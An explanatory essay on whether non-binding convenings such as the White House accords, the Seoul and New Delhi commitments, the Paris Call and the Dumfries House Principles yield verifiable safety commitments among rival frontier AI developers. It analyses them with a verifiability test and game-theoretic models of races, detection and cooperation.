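# Whether non-binding convenings can produce verifiable commitments among competing AI developers

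## Convenings, voluntary commitments and what makes a commitment verifiable

The few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, known as frontier developers, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Since 2023, governments and others have repeatedly brought them together, and the companies have jointly promised to take certain precautions. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out eight such promises, which President Biden announced on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on internal controls and outside audits. Neither document created a legal duty.

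Most joint promises by frontier developers came out of meetings like these two. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of courtroom sentencing software to the EU AI Act. The sample includes the developers' voluntary commitments because Rost regards them as the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable existing systems. That is one analyst's judgement, and the EU AI Act in the same sample is binding law. But Rost also considers the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six.

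Can a non-binding meeting produce verifiable commitments? A commitment is verifiable if someone other than the promiser can obtain evidence that settles whether it was kept. A developer that delays a model for extra tests loses time to its rivals, so it will want to know whether they run the same tests. A government that accepts a promise in place of a law will also want to know whether the promise is kept.

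### Texts without legal force

A convening is a meeting or series of meetings at which rival developers and others seek a common position. The convener, who has no power to bind the participants, invites them, hosts the talks and often manages the draft text. A company or government that puts its name to the text is a signatory.

Press accounts can easily confuse attending a meeting with signing the text it produces. On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France gathered political leaders and company heads for a remote meeting that led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and seven companies took part. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian Prime Minister's office, lists as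 signatories ten companies and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, but not Britain. The company counts probably differ because one covers the meeting and the other the text, though neither outlet explains the difference.

Signatories at a convening make voluntary commitments, which are public promises about future conduct that do not by themselves create a legal duty. In a contract, by contrast, the parties exchange promises, and the injured party can sue over a breach. A law binds everyone it covers, including those who never agreed to it, and a public authority enforces it.

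A convened text and a company's own policy are both voluntary, so the difference between them is small. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the developer tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. The company writes this framework alone and can change it without anyone else's agreement. In a convened text, several competitors agree to the same wording, so each can demand an explanation when another departs from it, although none can sue.

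The definition includes the words "by itself" because lawmakers can later copy a voluntary text into a statute. The signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that this might eventually make sense. For now, the United States is staying with a self-regulatory framework, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" is Trump's own phrase, and it fairly describes the force of such a text, since a signatory that breaks it risks its reputation and the trust of the other signatories but does not face a fine.

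### Who calls the meeting

Governments have called most of the meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how the global AI summits grew from ad hoc gatherings into a recurring process. They began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The main text from that meeting, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a statement by states and contains no company promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* credits the Declaration with an agreement by eight AI companies to "deepen" access to their future models before release, but that agreement must have been separate, since companies were not parties to the Declaration.

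Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai were joining them. The law firm Freshfields noted that some observers had criticised the commitments for being voluntary, but thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies took part. Their participation is the best argument for the non-binding form, because a voluntary commitment can cover both groups and no single legislature does.

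The next two summits moved away from the subject. In Paris in February 2025, 61 states signed a closing statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States, the United Kingdom and the leaders of the technology industry did not, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a non-binding declaration, according to Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, and companies signed a separate text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in focus across the series, from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to the "real-world impact" of AI at New Delhi.

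A private meeting under a neutral host works differently. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could champion a common set of principles. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, which promotes British-American relations, then ran confidential talks until the principles were launched on 4 December. Neither host has regulatory powers, and the Principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

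The companies can also meet among themselves, without an outsider drafting the text. In the 2023 commitments they promised to share information across the industry on managing AI risks, and in the 2026 accord they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord combines two kinds of convening, since a president called the first meeting and the companies are to hold the later ones. Talks among the companies alone require the least formality, but they also raise the most questions under competition law.

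| Event | Convener | Companies behind the text | What they promised or endorsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7 | Eight commitments, including tests before release and public reports on capabilities | White House |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK government | None on the Declaration; 8 in a separate agreement | Deeper access to models before release | UK government; Infosecurity Magazine |
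| Seoul, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16, with 4 more in February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | ITU; MLex |
| Paris, February 2025 | French government | None | Nothing; 61 states signed a statement | tv3.lt |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Indian government | Global developers and Indian companies | Usage statistics and multilingual evaluations | Nolan |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | US president | 6 | Internal controls, internal checks on them, external audit, board oversight | Infosecurity Magazine |
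| Paris Call, November 2026 | French president | 10 | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, early-warning systems | A Haber |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | Participants from at least 6 | Ten principles | Infobae |

Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all six events since 2023 at which named companies are known to have backed a text. Other companies' participation has varied. Google and Meta signed the accord in September 2026, but BetaKit reported that six weeks later neither had signed the Paris Call. A developer considering a burdensome promise needs to check who else has signed as well as the wording, because a rival that hasn't signed has promised nothing.

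### A test for verifiability

A commitment is verifiable if it meets three conditions:

- (a) It names an observable act.
- (b) Someone other than the promiser can get the evidence.
- (c) The parties would agree on what counts as a breach.

A developer might promise to "publish a safety framework by 31 March". On 1 April, anyone can check its website for the document without the developer's help. If the document is not there, the developer's fiercest competitor and its own lawyers would have to agree that it broke the promise. They could still disagree about whether a single page of generalities counts as a framework, so a careful drafter would specify what the document must contain. Agreement on what counts as a breach is a matter of degree, but this promise is clear enough to be verifiable.

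The promise to "develop AI responsibly" meets none of the conditions. It doesn't specify an action, so nobody knows what evidence to ask for. A developer that releases a model after two days of tests and one that waits six months can both say, without lying, that they kept the promise.

Most real commitments fall between these two because they fail one of the conditions, and the 2023 White House text has examples of each failure. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Hiring a security team is an observable act, but outsiders can't see the evidence because the records are inside the company, and publishing them in detail would help a thief. One way to get that evidence is through an external auditor, an outside body that assesses whether a developer's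 controls work as the developer says. The 2026 accord calls for such an assessment.

The companies also promised security tests before release, carried out "in part by independent experts". An outsider may well be able to confirm that experts took part, perhaps by asking them. But the published summary sets no minimum for their involvement, and a developer and its critics would disagree about whether one consultant for one week was enough. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks has a more basic defect, because no single act can show how a company ranks that research against its other projects and budgets.

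One of the eight commitments comes close to being verifiable. The companies undertook to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use. A reader can check whether a report exists, but the commitment again doesn't specify how thorough it must be.

A text that fails the test is not always flawed. One of the ten Dumfries House Principles, as listed in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Nobody could check a developer's conduct against that statement, but the Principles set out values by which people might judge later choices, and their drafters did not present them as duties. A problem arises if a company or minister later cites such a text as an assurance that a particular precaution is in place.

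The test also does not establish whether a developer kept its promise. A commitment is verifiable if its wording and the access to evidence would let someone check it, even if nobody has yet looked. It is verified once someone has obtained the evidence and reached a finding, which may be that the promiser broke it. It is kept if the promiser did what it promised, whether or not anyone knows. A developer might guard its model weights impeccably for years and have no way to show this to a sceptic, while another might miss a public deadline without consequence because nobody visited the website. The absence of any reported breach is therefore decent evidence that a developer kept a promise with a public deadline and many people watching, but almost no evidence to an outsider when the relevant information stays inside the company.

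### The New Delhi commitments under the test

The company text from the India AI Impact Summit is a good case for the test because its sponsors presented it as a step towards measurable outcomes. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) described the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as a voluntary framework meant to push participants beyond broad pledges towards such outcomes. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian organisations Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The announcement was a little confused. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, introduces "two significant commitments" but then counts four, the last two of which repeat parts of the second.

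The first of the two New Delhi commitments concerns how people use AI at work and in the wider economy. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that the organisations have committed to publish statistical insights from anonymised, aggregated and categorised usage data by the next AI summit. They may do so directly or, "where relevant", through contributions to international efforts. The aim is to inform policy on jobs, skills and education, and to allow comparison over time.

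This promise is fairly easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a developer has published something. The deadline, which could move, is the next summit, and according to The Asia Group, Switzerland has announced that it will host it in Geneva in 2027. A developer that has neither published nor contributed to anything by then will clearly have broken its promise. However, the reported wording sets no minimum, so a single chart might count. A company that contributes through "international efforts" could also point to a joint publication in which outsiders cannot tell its share from anyone else's.

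The second commitment is to strengthen the evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. Signatories will evaluate multilingual capabilities "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, 2026), but keep flexibility in choosing the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. They will also work with local partners on evaluations for under-represented languages.

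An evaluation is an act, but the commitment does not meet the other two conditions. The reported wording does not require a company to publish the results, so outsiders may never see them. The company also picks the languages, the benchmark and the model, so one test of one model in two languages would seem to satisfy the text. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary disclosure scheme that grew out of work by the G7 countries. Such reporting would help outsiders get evidence, but it would not settle how much evaluation is enough.

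The test does not measure whether a commitment addresses an important subject. The one promise at New Delhi with a deadline and public evidence was to publish usage statistics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, was less pleased. He said corridor discussions of child safety, national security and loss of control at the summit had been more urgent than ever, but none of these subjects had reached the official outcome.

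## Why a competitor would keep a promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, promise each other a month of safety tests before every release. The tests cost money and delay sales. If A skips them while B waits, A reaches customers a month earlier, and no court will penalise it. Whether A keeps the promise depends on what it expects to gain by keeping or breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard models of this situation, and a convening can do much more in one than in the other.

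### Two games that differ in one number

Each developer either keeps or breaks the promise, so there are four possible outcomes for A. The payoffs below are invented numbers that stand for everything A cares about, including profit and the risk of an accident.

| Outcome for A | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise (R) | 3 | 3 |
| A breaks it alone (T) | 5 | 2 |
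| Both break it (P) | 1 | 1 |
| A keeps it alone (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B keeps the promise, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A earns 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the promise whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both break it and earn 1 each instead of 3.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a developer that breaks the promise alone gets only 2, for instance because an untested release might cause an accident that damages the whole industry. A now prefers to keep the promise if B keeps it, and to break it if B breaks it. The situation is stable whether both keep the promise or both break it, and the developers can get stuck in the second, worse outcome just because neither trusts the other.

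How much trust do they need? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, state the condition for AI companies. If p is the probability that A assigns to B keeping the promise, A should keep it when

p·R + (1−p)·S > p·T + (1−p)·P

With the assurance payoffs, this gives p > 0.5, so A must think B is more likely than not to comply. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no value of p satisfies the condition.

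Askell and colleagues derive five factors from it that help companies cooperate. One is trust (a higher p). The other four concern the payoffs: larger gains from joint restraint, smaller losses for a company that holds back alone, smaller gains for one that cheats, and a worse result if everyone cheats. Cooperation here means only that each company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, while still competing on everything else.

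Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are competing for the lead, and that no leader is entrenched. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they do not believe but use as a worst case. They concede that the first assumption may be false, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better.

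### What talk alone can do

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A signature on a voluntary text is close to cheap talk, at least until someone has a way to check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies two tests to a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

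If two competing developers, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma, B has no reason to believe A's promise to run the tests. A earns more by skipping them even if B believes the promise, and A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true. B would skip its own tests even if it trusted A completely. A convener can extend the talks and improve the wording, but neither changes the payoffs.

The same statement is self-committing in the assurance game, because A wants to run the tests if it expects B to run them too, but it is still not self-signalling. An A that secretly plans to skip its tests earns 2 if B runs them and only 1 if B doesn't, so it would make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that B should learn nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the players reach the better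 outcome.

Aumann's stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin retell, shows how strongly each side may need to believe the other's promise before keeping its own. Two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. By the condition above, a hunter needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. Developers may well be in a similar position if one that waits alone risks losing its market.

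Laboratory experiments suggest that talk can help people cooperate. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, subjects played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents had done in the previous round. Talk and observation both produced more cooperation and better coordination than no information, but the results were far from perfect, and which worked better depended on the game. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often treat it as a coordination game, as if they took satisfaction in mutual cooperation. Companies with billions of dollars at stake can't be assumed to do the same.

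### Which game the developers are playing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance game. But a chief executive who meant to race regardless would also want his rivals to believe he was ready to pause, which weakens this evidence.

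In one model, two firms earn more as their technology advances, but each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the gains, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm stops if and only if its rival stops.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a developer to be worse off building superintelligence alone than if nobody built it. If winning the race is worth W, a catastrophe is a loss of D, and a developer that builds alone causes one with probability x, building alone is worse when x is greater than W/(W+D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone.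 One reader objected that winning could be as good as catastrophe is bad, for example to an individual who hopes that AI will save him from ageing and death. The threshold would then be 50%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that fit neither column of the table. In each round, a player who develops unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while two safe players earn only 1 each. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better once the total risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

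The two games can also shade into each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study something close to a pacing agreement, an agreement among developers to limit how fast they build or release more capable models. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured against a maximum development speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a race would be:

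- Below (1−g)(α−β), only racing is stable.
- Between that value and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is stable and racing by both firms from every starting point is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace together. If the leader slows down until its racing rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to make it race.

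No one has measured the hazard for actual developers, and it probably differs from promise to promise. A month's delay to avert a minor embarrassment looks like a prisoner's dilemma, while a joint halt before a system that all of them consider catastrophic looks more like an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival states, adds that position in the race also matters, because a front-runner may pause because it is ahead, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

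### Repetition and the chance of getting caught

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a promise will face the same rivals again. This can make a promise worth keeping even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose time is divided into periods, and a developer that breaks the promise keeps breaking it until caught. In each period, the other developer discovers the breach with probability q, the detection probability. After discovery, both developers break the promise permanently. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next period. If d = 0.8, a payoff next period counts for 80% of the same payoff this period.

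A developer that always keeps the promise, alongside a rival that does the same, earns R in every period:

R + d·R + d²·R + … = R/(1−d)

Call the value of breaking it V. The breaker earns T now. Next period it has either been caught, with probability q, and earns P from then on, or it has escaped and is back where it started:

V = T + d·[q·P/(1−d) + (1−q)·V]

Solving for V and comparing the two values gives the condition under which keeping the promise pays:

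**d·q·(R−P) ≥ (1−d)·(T−R)**

The left side is the profit a developer loses in each period after its cheating is discovered, R−P, multiplied by the chance of discovery and the weight the developer gives the future. The right side is the extra profit from a period of undetected cheating, T−R, which counts for more when the developer cares less about the future.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first table (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition reduces to q ≥ (1−d)/d.

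| Weight of the next period (d) | Lowest sufficient detection probability (q) | Average number of periods before discovery at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | None | – |

A patient developer keeps its promise even if a breach would typically go unnoticed for four periods. A developer that values the next period less than half as much as the current one will cheat even if discovery is certain. These numbers and the payoffs behind them are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's position.

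The condition makes keeping the promise rational only for a developer that expects the other to keep it too. If A expects B to break it in every period, A does best to break it as well. Repetition thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues observe, and talk becomes useful again. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two producers, one of whom proposes that both cut output. If each will retaliate against cheating and neither discounts the future too heavily, the proposal is self-committing. Participants at a convening can propose the rule in the same way, and each developer can hear the others accept it. The developers will then follow it only if they expect a breach to be detected.

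### What moves detection and the weight of the future

Verification raises q, but a self-interested developer changes its choice only when q crosses a threshold. At d = 0.6, better checks that raise q from 0.3 to 0.5 do not change the choice, but a further rise to 0.7 reverses it. A modest transparency measure can therefore have no effect on its own and still be worth having as part of a larger set.

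How quickly rivals can detect racing also matters. In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest capabilities for a fixed lag before deployment. During the lag, a firm that starts to race can build a lead that its rival never closes. At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk it survives only up to a maximum lag, and at high risk it survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could shorten or remove the lag.

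The weight of the future, d, depends on both a company's patience and the chance that the competition continues. Suppose a developer would give the next period a weight of 0.9 if it were sure the competition would continue. If there is a 10% chance that one company wins outright before then, d falls to 0.81 and the required q is about 0.23. A 40% chance lowers d to 0.54 and raises the required q to about 0.85, and at 50% no amount of detection is enough.

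*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a race with one winner and no later round. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1−e, where e is the enmity between teams. In a disaster, every team gets 0. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

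With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The teams choose once and cannot retaliate later, so nothing supports a promise between them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

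Any conclusion that depends on d also depends on whether AI development has such a finish line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a finish line speculative and think that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. But they say very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round, even without a sudden leap. A developer that expects its rival to be out of reach within a year has little reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises to that rival.

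Each additional rival lowers d, because it might end the race, and lowers q, because it is one more developer to watch. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for them. Secrecy also lowers q, because it hides breaches, and d, because a developer that cannot see its rivals' progress has to allow for the possibility that one of them is about to win.

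There is a serious argument against openness, though. In the example with two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Detection has to become even faster before early stopping is stable again.

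The first of these problems concerns information about capability, while q concerns compliance. An inspector who reports only that A ran the promised tests raises q without telling B how close A is to the next model. Under a pacing agreement, it will be harder to check compliance without revealing capability, because the developer has promised to limit its own progress.

### Three objections to the model

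Nobody knows the payoffs. Researchers have produced a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and a game in which both sides prefer recklessness, depending on the values they assign to winning and disaster. But for any payoffs with T greater than R and R greater than P, a higher q, a higher d and a smaller gain from cheating all make a promise easier to keep. A convener can therefore use the model to help choose between measures, but not to determine whether a detection probability of 0.4 will be enough for a particular promise.

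Companies are also made up of people with different priorities, so a chief executive may sign the text and a product team with a deadline may skip the test. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company can defect without intending to, and that an unclear agreement may make it hard to tell whether a company has broken it. Rivals will then sometimes accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. If a compliant developer faces a 10% chance per period of a false accusation that ends cooperation for good, the detection probability needed at d = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Clearer wording would help, as would a rule that forgives a first apparent breach, although forgiveness also reduces the expected penalty for deliberate cheating.

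Divisions within a company can also help sustain a promise. Staff who care about the promise may resist a breach or report it, which raises q without formal inspection. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement on pacing signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

The last objection is that reputation spans many issues, so a developer that breaks a safety promise may also lose the confidence of customers, recruits and governments. If this lowers its payoff by one further unit in every period after discovery, the detection probability needed at d = 0.6 falls from 0.67 to 0.44. But a developer's other relationships can also protect it when it cheats. A rival that sells A computing power, or a government that depends on A's models, may prefer to overlook the breach.

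Even without such ties, a developer that carries out its threat to break the promise for good also hurts itself. After a breach, both developers earn 1 per period when they could return to 3, so each has a reason to resume cooperating, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the threat to race is credible as long as the hazard stays below a ceiling, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. When the hazard is high enough, the developers don't need the threat, because each prefers to pace regardless of what the other has done before.

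## How a convener brings rival developers to a common text

A developer may be willing to keep a safety promise if its rivals do the same, but it has to find out whether they would. It could invite them to talks, but they might suspect a plan to slow them down, and a meeting of competitors raises competition law questions. An invitation from an outside host is easier to accept. The host then has to choose the guests and the subject, run the talks, settle a draft and collect signatures. The promise can become weaker or lose a party at any of these steps.

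### Why rivals accept the invitation

King Charles has no power over AI policy, yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology leaders came to Dumfries House at his invitation in September 2026. In WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributed the King's ability to convene such meetings to the glamour of royalty and to Britain's position as an early pioneer of AI that does not compete with the United States and China. According to The National, Britain can't match either country in computing power or number of developers, so it has tried to place itself at the centre of the debate on oversight. Britain does have some stake in the industry, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

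President Macron was a less neutral host for the Paris Call, because Mistral AI, one of the developers that signed it, is French. But a head of state can offer companies direct contact with the governments that may regulate them. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of eight other countries took part, along with the US Treasury Secretary and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. Macron could also build on earlier talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June.

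Both hosts benefited from timing. The King's first meeting came just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that frontier development should slow down. Macron held his meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, where AI was already a main topic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Guests and agenda

A host can exclude a subject before the talks begin. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, St George's House, a conference centre at Windsor Castle, held a consultation on the threats and opportunities of AI. Its four working groups covered misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and lawmaking. According to the final report, St George's House's *AI* (2023), the framework "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias. A group working to that agenda was unlikely to promise anything about loss of control, even if everyone present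 would have agreed to. The Dumfries House Principles, by contrast, refer to "potential existential risks".

The choice of guests matters because only some can commit a company. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks after the King's September meeting, had earlier held an AI conference for computer scientists, entrepreneurs, politicians, journalists and a pastor. That mix suits a debate about values, but few of those guests could make promises about releasing a model. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, represented the company at the King's September meeting, and Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader, did so in December. Neither job normally includes deciding when a model is ready. The Paris meeting had more senior company representatives, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

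The host and the agenda both changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits. The British government convened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023). They agreed to identify risks and opportunities and collaborate on research, and emphasised the need for safety tests. Fox News' *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk* (2023) reported that both the United States and China signed.

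France and its co-organiser India chose a wider agenda for the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, the closing statement warned against market concentration and treated sustainability as a priority. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories; the usual figure of 61 includes regional blocs. China signed again, but the United States and Britain refused.

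The United States and Britain refused to sign for almost opposite reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The American delegation reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. To satisfy both, the convener would have had to cut material for the United States and add material for Britain.

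Observers disagree about whether the British explanation was sincere. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain may have cared more about its relationship with Washington than about the wording. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interprets Britain's position more kindly, as a defence of Bletchley's legacy. Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, partly supports the British complaint, criticising the summit for turning to "boosterism" instead of continuing the work on safety.

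The US administration changed between the two summits, as well as the agenda. President Biden's administration had signed at Bletchley, but President Trump's refused in Paris, where Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry. Britain might have signed a narrower text on safety, but the United States probably wouldn't have.

A third kind of host brings different priorities. On 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris Call, Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The day before, a UN scientific panel published a brief arguing that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrower systems of their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Many countries without a frontier developer will find that useful, but rival frontier developers seem very unlikely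 to choose it as the subject of their own talks.

### Confidential talks and the draft

Ditchley's confidential discussions lasted about three months. In private, a developer can say which clause it would accept without customers or investors treating the remark as a promise, and it can change its mind without embarrassment. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from learning which proposals the companies rejected. If someone suggested a fixed delay before each release and one company refused, the published principles would look the same as if nobody had suggested it.

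Drafting also gives the host influence. In the one-text procedure, a mediator writes a single draft, collects each party's objections separately and revises it until nobody can improve it without losing a party's support. Companies therefore criticise the mediator's wording rather than a rival's proposal. The mediator decides how to answer each objection, and can often satisfy a reluctant party by changing "will" to "should" or adding "where appropriate". Neither Ditchley nor the French presidency is known to have followed this exact procedure, but Ditchley both facilitated the talks and published the result.

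Unlike at least one earlier Ditchley meeting, this one produced a common text. The Ditchley Foundation's (2020) note on a February 2020 conference has a section headed "Ideas, not consensus". It records a remark that the discussion felt like a constitutional convention, and that it would be difficult to choose delegates for a real one who could win public consensus. The King's guests faced a milder form of this problem. Nobody had elected them to set limits for AI, but they could speak for their own companies.

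### Who stands behind the Dumfries House Principles

Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, but it is much less clear whether any of them signed anything. The National describes the ten principles as "industry-backed", and Head Topics' *King Charles warns little time to lose* reported that leading AI firms had agreed them. Neither outlet names a signatory, nor do WSOC-TV or IT-Online. The safest conclusion is that several of the companies helped to develop the text, but no signature is on public record.

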